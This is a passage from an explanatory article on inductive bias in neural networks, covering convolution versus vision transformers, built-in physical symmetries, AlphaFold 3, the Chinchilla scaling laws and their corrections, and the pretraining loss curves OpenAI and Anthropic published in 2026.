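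The altered copies of each picture, known as augmentations, also encode developers' knowledge. Adding mirror images, as Sun and colleagues did, trains the network to ignore the difference between left and right. This works for boats, but a mirrored road sign can point drivers the wrong way. Matching small pieces of a picture to large ones assumes that the picture has one main subject, which is truer of a cat portrait than of a microscope slide full of cells.

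Which pictures a network trains on also makes a large difference. Meta's team started with 17 billion Instagram images and used an earlier network to pick 1.7 billion that covered many kinds of content evenly. They added pictures similar to those in existing datasets, and drew 10% of the training batches from ImageNet, without its labels. Training on this mixture instead of unselected Instagram images raised accuracy from 84.8% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 70.1% to 87.0% on photographs of plant and animal species.

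The training task can also need correcting. As DINOv3 trained, it got steadily better at naming objects, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at marking their outlines. To counter this, Siméoni and colleagues added a loss term that keeps the similarities between image patches close to those in an earlier version of the network.

One objection to Lao is that every learning system depends on human choices, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is mostly terminological. Lao accepts that such choices are unavoidable but wants researchers to state them, so that others can tell where a method will fail. Some assumptions come from physics rather than people's habits, such as the assumption that parts of a scene that move together usually belong to the same object.

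### Are human labels still indispensable?

*On The State of Data In Computer Vision*, a 2021 survey by Emam, Kondrich and colleagues, concluded that labeled real-world data was indispensable "for the time being", and that self-supervised learning worked best alongside it. Its authors all worked at Scale AI, which sells data labeling, but the evidence at the time supported their conclusions. The survey also reported that labels for one task can be of limited use for another. An object detector that started from random weights and trained for long enough did as well as one pretrained on ImageNet's labels, unless it had less than a tenth of the usual detection data.

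The conclusion no longer holds for learning general visual features. DINOv3 and Fan and colleagues' networks learn them without labels, and match or beat networks trained with labels or captions. It still holds for most of the steps that follow. Somebody has to label examples to train a detector to find the objects its users care about, and Fan and colleagues' networks could answer questions only after the language model had trained on sample questions with answers. Developers also need labels to measure errors. A hospital that wants to know how many tumors a program misses needs scans in which someone has already found the tumors.

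## Structure built into the network

Even when a network learns its own features, people choose its architecture before training begins. AlexNet's designers decided that each filter would be the same everywhere in the image, and training could not change that. Such decisions are a large part of a network's inductive bias. They help most when data is scarce. Whether they do harm when data is plentiful depends on how accurate the assumptions behind them are.

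### An expert against an average

Suppose a harbor master wants to predict a ferry's average delay. The true average is 10 minutes, and the delays of single crossings have a variance of 100, so a typical crossing differs from the average by about 10 minutes. An experienced captain says the average is 8 minutes.

If a developer writes "8" into the program as a fixed rule, the squared error is (10 − 8)² = 4, however many crossings the harbor records. The average of n recorded crossings has an expected squared error of 100/n, which is 20 after five crossings and 4 after 25. The plain average therefore has a lower expected squared error than the captain's 8 from the 26th crossing on.

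The developer can also combine the two, treating the captain's opinion as if it were 25 recorded crossings. With x̄ for the recorded average, the estimate and its expected squared error are

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{25 \times 8 + n\bar{x}}{25 + n}, \qquad \text{error} = \left(\frac{25 \times 2}{25 + n}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{n}{25 + n}\right)^2 \frac{100}{n} = \frac{100}{25 + n}$$

The first term of the error comes from the captain's mistake and the second from chance.

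| Crossings recorded | Fixed rule | Plain average | Captain's opinion worth 25 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.098 |

With these numbers, the captain's opinion always helps as much as 25 extra crossings would, which is a lot when there are only five crossings and almost nothing when there are 1,000.

The fixed rule is a hard constraint that no data can change, while the combined estimate uses a soft preference that data gradually outweighs. A soft preference can still make the estimate worse for a while. If the captain had said 0 and the developer had given that the same weight, the error would be 70 after five crossings and 0.15 after 1,000, worse than the plain average both times. But it would keep shrinking, while a fixed rule of 0 would always have an error of 100. If the captain had said exactly 10, the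 fixed rule would have no error.

### What a convolution assumes

A network's architecture sets hard constraints. Developers express soft preferences in other ways, such as adding a term to the loss or training on altered copies of the pictures.

A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. A layer that computes 64 outputs at every pixel has about 3.2 million outputs. If the layer is fully connected, every output has its own weight for every input, so the layer has about 483 billion weights, more than all of Llama 3.1 405B. A convolutional layer with filters of 3 by 3 pixels has 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 weights.

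Two assumptions greatly reduce the number of weights. The first is locality, meaning that each output depends only on the 27 numbers in its own 3-by-3 neighborhood, which cuts the total to 87 million. The second is that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere, so all 50,176 positions can share one set of weights. This sharing leads to translation equivariance: if a boat moves ten pixels to the right, the filters' outputs also move ten pixels to the right.

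A fully connected layer could in principle learn the same filters by setting nearly all its weights to zero and repeating the rest, but it would need a huge number of examples. A convolutional layer is restricted to such filters from the start. This restriction suits photographs, where neighboring pixels usually belong to the same thing. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025) points out that it suits QR codes much less, because their pixels change abruptly and one square doesn't help predict the next.

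### Pictures without convolution

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation, drops locality. Its main operation is attention. For each token i, the network computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, which are all lists of numbers. The weight that token i gives to token j, and the new description of token i, are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

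where d is the length of the query. The fraction works like the one that turned scores into probabilities in Brenneis's network, so the weights add up to 1. A convolution always combines the same neighbors, whereas attention can draw on any token, near or far, depending on what the tokens contain.

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied an almost unmodified transformer to pictures. Comparing every pixel with every other would take 2.5 billion weights per picture, so their Vision Transformer first cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treats each of the 196 squares as a token. It also adds a learned list of numbers for each square's position. These lists initially contain no information about which squares are neighbors, so the network has to learn that from the pictures.

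Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the Vision Transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With a random sample of 9 million pictures from JFT-300M, a small Vision Transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used about the same compute, but with 90 million or more it did better. Trained on all 300 million, the largest Vision Transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. BiT-L, a large convolutional network trained on the same labeled pictures, reached 87.54% with about four times the compute. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet and on the JFT-300M pictures without their labels, reached about 88.5% with about five times the compute. In a more controlled comparison, Vision Transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy.

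In experiments by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, a convolutional network did better than a transformer when both were trained on 9 million pictures, but worse when they were trained on 90 million. The transformer learned some of the structure that its designers had left out. Its position embeddings were similar for neighboring image patches, and part of the attention in its early layers went only to nearby patches, much as in a convolution. Adding convolutional layers in front of the transformer helped small models slightly and did not help large ones.

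More data helped only if the network was large enough to use it. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, by Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), the smallest model did equally well however many pictures it trained on, while the largest ones still improved when the number of pictures grew from one billion to three billion.

### Convolutional networks with the same budget

Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks could not match Vision Transformers at large scale. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) doubted this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, because most comparisons had used convolutional designs that were several years old. They trained a newer design, NFNet, on about four billion labeled pictures. After further training on ImageNet, it reached 90.3% accuracy, or 90.4% with a better final stage, using about 110,000 hours of processor time. They estimated that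 two Vision Transformers with published scores of 90.2% and 90.3% would take 120,000 and 130,000 hours, respectively, on the same processors. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had already reported that a modernized convolutional network was competitive with the leading transformers on several image tasks.

The results match closely, but the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Smith and colleagues compared their results with scores that other teams had published, and NFNet was tuned for their processors and runs less well on others. Still, the match is enough to rule out the simple claim that convolution holds back large networks. If locality and weight sharing limited what the convolutional network could learn, it should have stopped improving at some point, but it was still improving at four billion pictures. For ordinary photographs, these assumptions seem close enough to the truth to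 do no measurable harm, though at that scale they weren't helping much either.

### Symmetries that are exactly true

Physics offers assumptions with no error in them. If somebody rotates a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network f is equivariant if it follows the same rule for every such change g:

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

More data can make a built-in symmetry less useful, since a network may learn the same symmetry from examples. But no amount of training data can remove the constraint if it is wrong, because it is fixed in the network's design.

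Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, simulated 400,000 scenes of solid objects falling and colliding. They trained an ordinary transformer and one with built-in equivariance to rotations, shifts and reflections to predict where every object would be a moment later. Over budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the best loss for a budget of C operations followed

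$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

The equivariant network had about half the loss of the ordinary transformer at every compute budget. By the first formula, the transformer would need roughly 13 times as much compute to halve its loss. The two curves would meet at about 10²⁷ operations if the formulas were exact, but the exponents are too uncertain to tell whether the curves meet at all.

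Brehmer and colleagues found that, when data was scarce, an ordinary transformer could become as accurate as an equivariant one. They trained it for thousands of passes on a small set of scenes, rotating and shifting the scenes differently each time. When they trained it on each scene only once, rotating and shifting the scenes made no difference.

The advantage in compute is also less certain in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but equivariant networks use current processors less efficiently. Two of their models with the same operation count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in actual training time, which would cancel most of the 13-fold advantage.

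### Two results from molecules

Chemists need to know the forces on atoms to simulate how a molecule moves. Quantum-mechanical calculations of these forces are accurate but slow, so researchers train networks to imitate them. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, compared four such networks on up to 34 million training examples. All four repeatedly update their representation of each atom using information from nearby atoms, but they differ in how much geometry is built into the design. The loss fell as a power of the compute, and the exponent depended on the design.

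| Network | Built-in geometry | Exponent | Loss left after ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | None | 0.14 | 72% |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.17 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.26 | 56% |
| eSEN | More detailed shapes that turn with the molecule | 0.40 | 40% |

Unlike Brehmer and colleagues, who had found that the advantage of built-in symmetry was roughly constant, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that it grew with scale. They also tried encouraging symmetry in the plain network by adding a loss term for five rotated copies of each molecule. The exponent stayed at 0.14, and each training step took six times as much compute. The four designs differ in more than symmetry, which may explain part of the gap between their exponents. But eSEN's exponent also rose when the only change was letting it use more detailed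 shapes.

In the same month, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues in Berkeley reported nearly the opposite in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (2025). They trained an ordinary transformer with a billion parameters on atoms' types and coordinates. They built no symmetry into it and gave it no list of which atoms are close together. With the same data and training compute, its accuracy on energies and forces was competitive with that of an eSEN network with 6 million parameters, and it ran faster.

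They then looked at what the network had learned. In the early layers, attention between two atoms fell roughly with the square of their distance, as electrical forces do. It faded at about the distance where designers of other networks usually cut off interactions by hand. When they rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99.

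The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also started with ordinary transformers but could not train large ones stably, so their plain network is a different and perhaps weaker design. Kreiman and colleagues first trained their transformer to predict molecules as sequences of tokens, the way a language model trains on text. But they compared it with eSEN at only one compute budget, which can't show which would improve faster with more compute. That would require training both at many budgets on the same molecules.

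Learning a law of physics approximately isn't always enough. In a simulation, small errors in the forces accumulate, and the molecule slowly gains or loses energy that it should conserve. Kreiman and colleagues saw this happen when their transformer predicted forces directly. They added a constraint from physics by training it further to calculate forces from the slope of its predicted energy, and the energy then stayed constant in five test molecules.

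### AlphaFold drops its geometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the second version, which had a great deal of chemistry built into its design. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and AlphaFold 2 gave each one a position, a direction and a set of angles for its side chain. During training, carefully tuned penalties discouraged chemically impossible shapes.

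AlphaFold 3, described in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), has no equivariance built into its network. Instead, it is trained on randomly rotated and shifted copies of structures. To make a prediction, it starts from random positions for all the atoms and improves them step by step. It is more accurate than the previous version on single proteins and on pairs of proteins that bind to each other, and it also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

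The team made the change for two reasons. They had already noticed that removing most of the geometric machinery from AlphaFold 2 reduced its accuracy only modestly. And a representation made for amino acids doesn't fit other molecules, so keeping it would have meant adding special cases for each kind. The ferry example leaves out this drawback of built-in constraints, which can be true for one problem but hinder developers who want to solve a wider one.

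AlphaFold 3 still uses other biological knowledge. For each protein, it receives the sequences of related proteins from other species. Two places in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 3 uses much less computation on these sequences than AlphaFold 2 did, but it depends on them about as much, and its predictions are still worse for proteins with few known relatives.

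Without the old constraints, AlphaFold 3 also made a new kind of mistake. It predicted neat structures in stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues largely fixed this by adding to the training data predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, which drew such stretches as long, loose loops. The training examples therefore supplied some of what the old design had contributed. We can't tell from the comparison how much the geometry contributed by itself, because the team changed many other parts at the same time.

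### Some bias is always needed

All of these networks had some structure built in. The Vision Transformer applies the same weights to every square of an image. Brehmer and colleagues' ordinary transformer does not use the order of its inputs, because the objects in a scene have no natural order.

The no-free-lunch theorem explains why. Suppose a program has to learn a yes-or-no rule about two on-off switches, and it has been given the right answers for three of the four combinations. Two rules fit those answers, and they disagree about the fourth combination. If all possible rules are equally likely, every learning program will be right half the time on that last case, and more computation won't help. To do better, the program needs an assumption, such as that simple rules are more common than complicated ones.

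*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to argue that an AI system has to specialize, since it can improve only by fitting the problems it will meet. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because the theorem averages over all conceivable problems. Nearly all of those are pure noise, while the problems people care about have a lot in common. One set of modest assumptions might work for most of them, as the transformer's assumptions have for text, pictures and molecules. The theorem also does not settle who has to supply the assumptions, which was the subject of a well-known debate.

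### Marcus and LeCun

In October 2017, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus debated Yann LeCun at New York University on whether AI needs more innate machinery. Marcus said it does. He argues that children are born with a good deal of structure for learning about the world, and he later listed what a machine should have from the start. The list includes representations of objects that persist over time, causality, algebra-like operations on variables, and translation invariance. Convolution largely provides translation invariance, and LeCun is the researcher best known for developing convolutional networks.

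LeCun wanted as little built-in structure as possible. A few months later, in a discussion at Stanford, he called structure a "necessary evil". He thinks it makes learning faster but is always somewhat wrong and will eventually hold a system back. In the 2026 paper by Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues, they call for models with strong assumptions about the world. This resembles Marcus's position, except that they propose that the models acquire most of these assumptions through self-supervised learning.

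The image experiments support LeCun's first point but not his second. Convolution sped up learning from small datasets, and a network could do without it given enough pictures, but it still wasn't a handicap at four billion pictures. AlphaFold 3 is better evidence for his second point, because the old structure was a handicap there.

The best evidence for Marcus's view is the molecular result, in which building in symmetry helped more as scale increased. That result supports building in exact laws of physics, but most of the items on his list are concepts such as cause and object, which are much harder to state exactly. Brehmer and colleagues came closest to testing one of these concepts. Both of their transformers were given in advance which surfaces belonged to the same object, and moved each object as a rigid whole, which improved predictions substantially in early trials. However, the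 simulator supplied the list of objects, while a robot looking at a cluttered table has to identify the objects itself.

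## Scaling laws and whether the gains continue

The loss of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's molecule networks fell as a power of the training compute, as it does for language models. Researchers call a formula that relates loss to compute in this way a scaling law. Developers fit a scaling law to small, cheap training runs and use it to predict whether a large run would be worth the money.

### What a power law predicts

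Banko and Brill's accuracy rose by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in text. With a power law, each tenfold increase removes the same share of the loss instead of the same amount. In its simplest form, with D for the amount of data,

$$L = \frac{k}{D^{\beta}}$$

If β is 0.1, ten times the data reduces the loss to 79% of its original value and a hundred times reduces it to 63%, but no amount brings it to zero. The curve is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes.

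In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu measured how neural networks' error falls as training data grows for four kinds of task. Error fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.07 for word prediction, 0.13 for translation, and 0.3 for speech recognition and image classification. Ten times the data therefore halved the errors in speech recognition but cut the loss in word prediction by only 15%.

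They expected the line to bend at both ends. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. As the data grows, the loss approaches a floor, because nobody can be certain whether the next sentence of a story starts with "The sail" or "The crew". Between these extremes, better architectures lowered the line but didn't make it steeper, whereas the design of the molecule networks changed the exponent.

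### From OpenAI's advice to Chinchilla

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended the method to the size of the model in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens, they found

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

Each formula applies when the other quantity is large enough not to limit performance. Using ten times as many parameters reduces the loss to 84% of its previous value, and using ten times as much data reduces it to 80%. The network's proportions, such as its relative depth and width, hardly affected the loss.

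A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. That is where the usual rule of six operations per parameter comes from:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only the parameters used. Kaplan's team advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, the team recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

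That advice turned out to be wrong. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate. They also fitted one formula for both:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

E is the lowest possible loss, the second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 406.4/4,868 = 0.083 and the data term is 410.7/2,517 = 0.163, so the total loss is about 1.94. Gopher's size term is smaller, 0.052, but its data term is 0.251, so its total is 1.99.

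The team trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5% correctly, compared with 60% for Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly training changes the parameters, for the earlier advice. Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both results in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) and found other causes. Kaplan's team had left the last layer's computation out of its count, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and used the same training settings for models of every size. These small technical choices led companies to train models that were too big for their data.

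### The 2024 correction

Chinchilla's formula had a mistake of its own. It implied that the best model for Gopher's budget had about 40 billion parameters, while the paper's other two methods pointed to nearly 70 billion. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recovered the data points from a chart in the paper and fitted the formula again. Their *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) gives

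$$L = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2{,}085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The original error margins were also far too narrow, since margins that tight would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. One of Chinchilla's developers confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The new formula agrees with the other two methods and recommends about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute budget, the same ratio used to train Chinchilla.

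The table applies both formulas to three models. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on different text with a different tokenizer, so its row shows what a model of its size would score on DeepMind's data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss, 2022 formula | Loss, 2024 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
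| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.82 | 1.89 |

Developers no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target. That ratio minimizes the cost of training, but a model that serves millions of people costs more to run than to train. A smaller model trained at a higher ratio is cheaper to run, and Llama 3.1 405B was trained at nearly twice the old target.

### How fast the returns diminish

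With b = 0.28, halving the data term takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 12 times the data. Training Chinchilla on 17 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion would do this and lower its loss by 0.08. Halving the term again would take about 200 trillion tokens and lower the loss by only 0.04. With the corrected exponent, each halving takes only about 6.7 times the data.

Halving the size term takes 7.7 times the parameters by the 2022 formula and 7.3 times by the 2024 one. Halving both the size and data terms takes about 90 times the compute by the 2022 formula and 50 times by the 2024 one. But the 2024 formula has a higher floor, so there is less loss left to remove. In the table, using 62 times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by 0.12 by the 2022 formula and 0.08 by the 2024 one.

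These numbers are small, but so was the difference in predicted loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, 0.05 (0.03 by the corrected formula), which came with a gain of more than seven points on MMLU. A scaling law can't show whether the next reduction of 0.05 will bring as large a gain.

### Why a lower loss can mean a lot or a little

Suppose a task requires ten tokens in a row to be exactly right, as in copying a long serial number, and the model has a loss of ℓ on each. Its chance of success is

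$$P = e^{-10\ell}$$

If ℓ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, success rises from 0.7% to 8%. If it halves again, success reaches 29%. But halving a loss of 0.01 only raises success from 90% to 95%. A user might therefore see no change, a sudden new ability or a slight improvement from the same halving of the loss. Most real tasks are less strict, because many answers are acceptable, but the gains can be just as uneven.

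The loss is also an average over all tokens, so a model can lower its loss on computer code by getting better at predicting brackets and standard phrases without getting better at finding bugs. A model with a high loss can also be very useful. As an extreme example, Ivanov's LessWrong post *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* describes a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable.

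### Thirteen models from OpenAI

Until recently, the leading companies kept their models' losses secret, so outsiders had to judge progress from finished products. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a shared measure that companies could use to set safety limits, partly because Pachocki regards AI models as fundamentally compressors of data.

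OpenAI measured the average loss per token, also called log-perplexity, of 13 models from GPT-3.5 onward on code from its own software that it had kept out of training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 0.904 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model in November 2026. An unreleased model had reached 0.732. A loss of 0.904 means that the model typically assigned the correct next token a probability of 40% (e^−0.904), and 0.761 means 47%.

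METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the series in Cotra and Denain (2026), *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In these fits, the loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, getting from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken six and a half years instead of two and a half. The factor of seven is rough, because only a few models came after the break. Different ways of fitting the trend give factors from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work.

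The chart's horizontal axis is time, so it does not show a scaling law. OpenAI may have changed the parameter count, training text, architecture and training method between models. A steeper fall could come from more compute, better use of the same compute, or both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the figures but would like to see them plotted against training compute. That plot would still reflect changes in data and method unless OpenAI held them fixed.

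The measurement is also open to doubt. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the chart corrects for this. A tokenizer that puts more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are.

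Ivanov's results weaken this last objection, although he did not test OpenAI's models. He tested 19 publicly downloadable models on text published after all of them had finished training, and corrected for their different tokenizers. Losses on code, web pages and other material correlated strongly, and he reached the same conclusions whichever loss he used.

A second company's figures help more. On December 4, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the loss curve of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. This is the same Jared Kaplan who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Anthropic measures loss on other data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Dividing the figures in 机器之心's report by the time between models gives these rates:

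| Period | Loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview to an internal model (November 2026) | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

The last row probably overstates the speed-up, because it compares a model that some customers could use with one that none could. Still, Anthropic's loss was falling before 2026 and has fallen faster since. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a speed-up at Anthropic, but finds it less clear than the one at OpenAI, whose curve had been flatter beforehand. A quirk of OpenAI's test set is unlikely to explain both.

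### Equal losses, unequal models

Loss is an incomplete measure of ability, since OpenAI's own models with the same loss don't do equally well. The table compares their losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. The figures come from 机器之心.

| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
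| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The models o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. OpenAI trained them with a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. This training added 22 points to the benchmark score between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had the same loss, 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

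Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that the loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Kaplan therefore opposes a safety limit based on loss alone, which would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Because no customer pays for a low loss, companies could also make their losses look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining.

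Ivanov estimated how much progress doesn't depend on a lower loss. He predicted the capability score of each of his 19 models from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so a lower loss didn't account for about half of the trend. That share is very uncertain, with a range of 35% to 75%, and the leading companies' models may behave differently.

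The timing of the gains doesn't match the changes in loss either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Those three measures lean toward programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts each, showed no speed-up.

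In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looks at the trend separately for each company. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. He suspects that reinforcement learning gave both companies the same boost at different times. However, OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply only in 2026, and its capability scores did not start rising faster then.

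On December 5, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens to work on a problem. They think the mix of this skill and low loss behind OpenAI's models has changed over time. A model could then get much better at predicting text while its test scores kept rising at their old pace. This is a plausible guess, and Techkoll says METR presented it as an unfinished note.

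A falling loss is good evidence that pretraining is improving, but it only weakly predicts how much better the finished models will be at any particular task.

### Less compute than people thought

The simplest explanation for the faster fall would be that companies are using far more compute for each model, and for OpenAI this may be part of the reason. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times estimates, based on Epoch AI's work, that GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations in 2018 and GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ in 2026. That is about fifty million times as many, or a roughly ninefold increase each year.

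According to Anthropic's figures, however, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, and 机器之心 adds that many used much less. Many of them therefore used less than three times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, yet were far more capable. Kaplan says outsiders have tended to overestimate Anthropic's compute. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is an outside estimate, so it could also be too high.

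Kaplan credits algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that get more out of each operation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would achieve as much as 3.6 × 10²⁷ in 2024. In smaller experiments for *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han traced more of the savings to better data than to better models.

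This limits what the formulas of 2020 and 2022 can predict. The constants A, B and E and the exponents describe one method and one kind of text, and they change whenever either improves. A developer can still use the formula to decide how to divide a budget, but predicting the loss of next year's models would require values that nobody has yet.

Compute still matters, because companies also use it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, none of which counts toward the total for a single pretraining run. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, but it would need a great deal of compute to find out how.

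### Did pretraining flatten?

In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, who co-designed AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, told Reuters that the results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The next month he told a conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power was growing faster than the supply of human text. Around the same time, the press reported that OpenAI's next big model had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3.

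OpenAI released that model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it seemed to prove the point. The company called it its largest model yet and charged 30 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o. Many users could hardly tell the two models apart, and GPT-4.5 scored lower than smaller reasoning models in mathematics and programming.

OpenAI's figures support much of this. thezvi points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Raschka reads the same chart as confirming his long-held view that pretraining was not plateauing. He is right about 2026, but the chart is nearly flat for most of the time he was saying so. OpenAI's progress in those years came mainly from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

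GPT-4.5 is evidence against the critics' further claim that the flat stretch marked a limit of the method, since making the model larger lowered the loss from 0.904 to 0.876. The improvement was expensive and users didn't value it much, as one would expect from a power law with steeply diminishing returns. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it was as large as the company's own scaling law predicted. The loss of Anthropic's models fell between 2023 and 2025, though it stayed flat across three versions of Sonnet.

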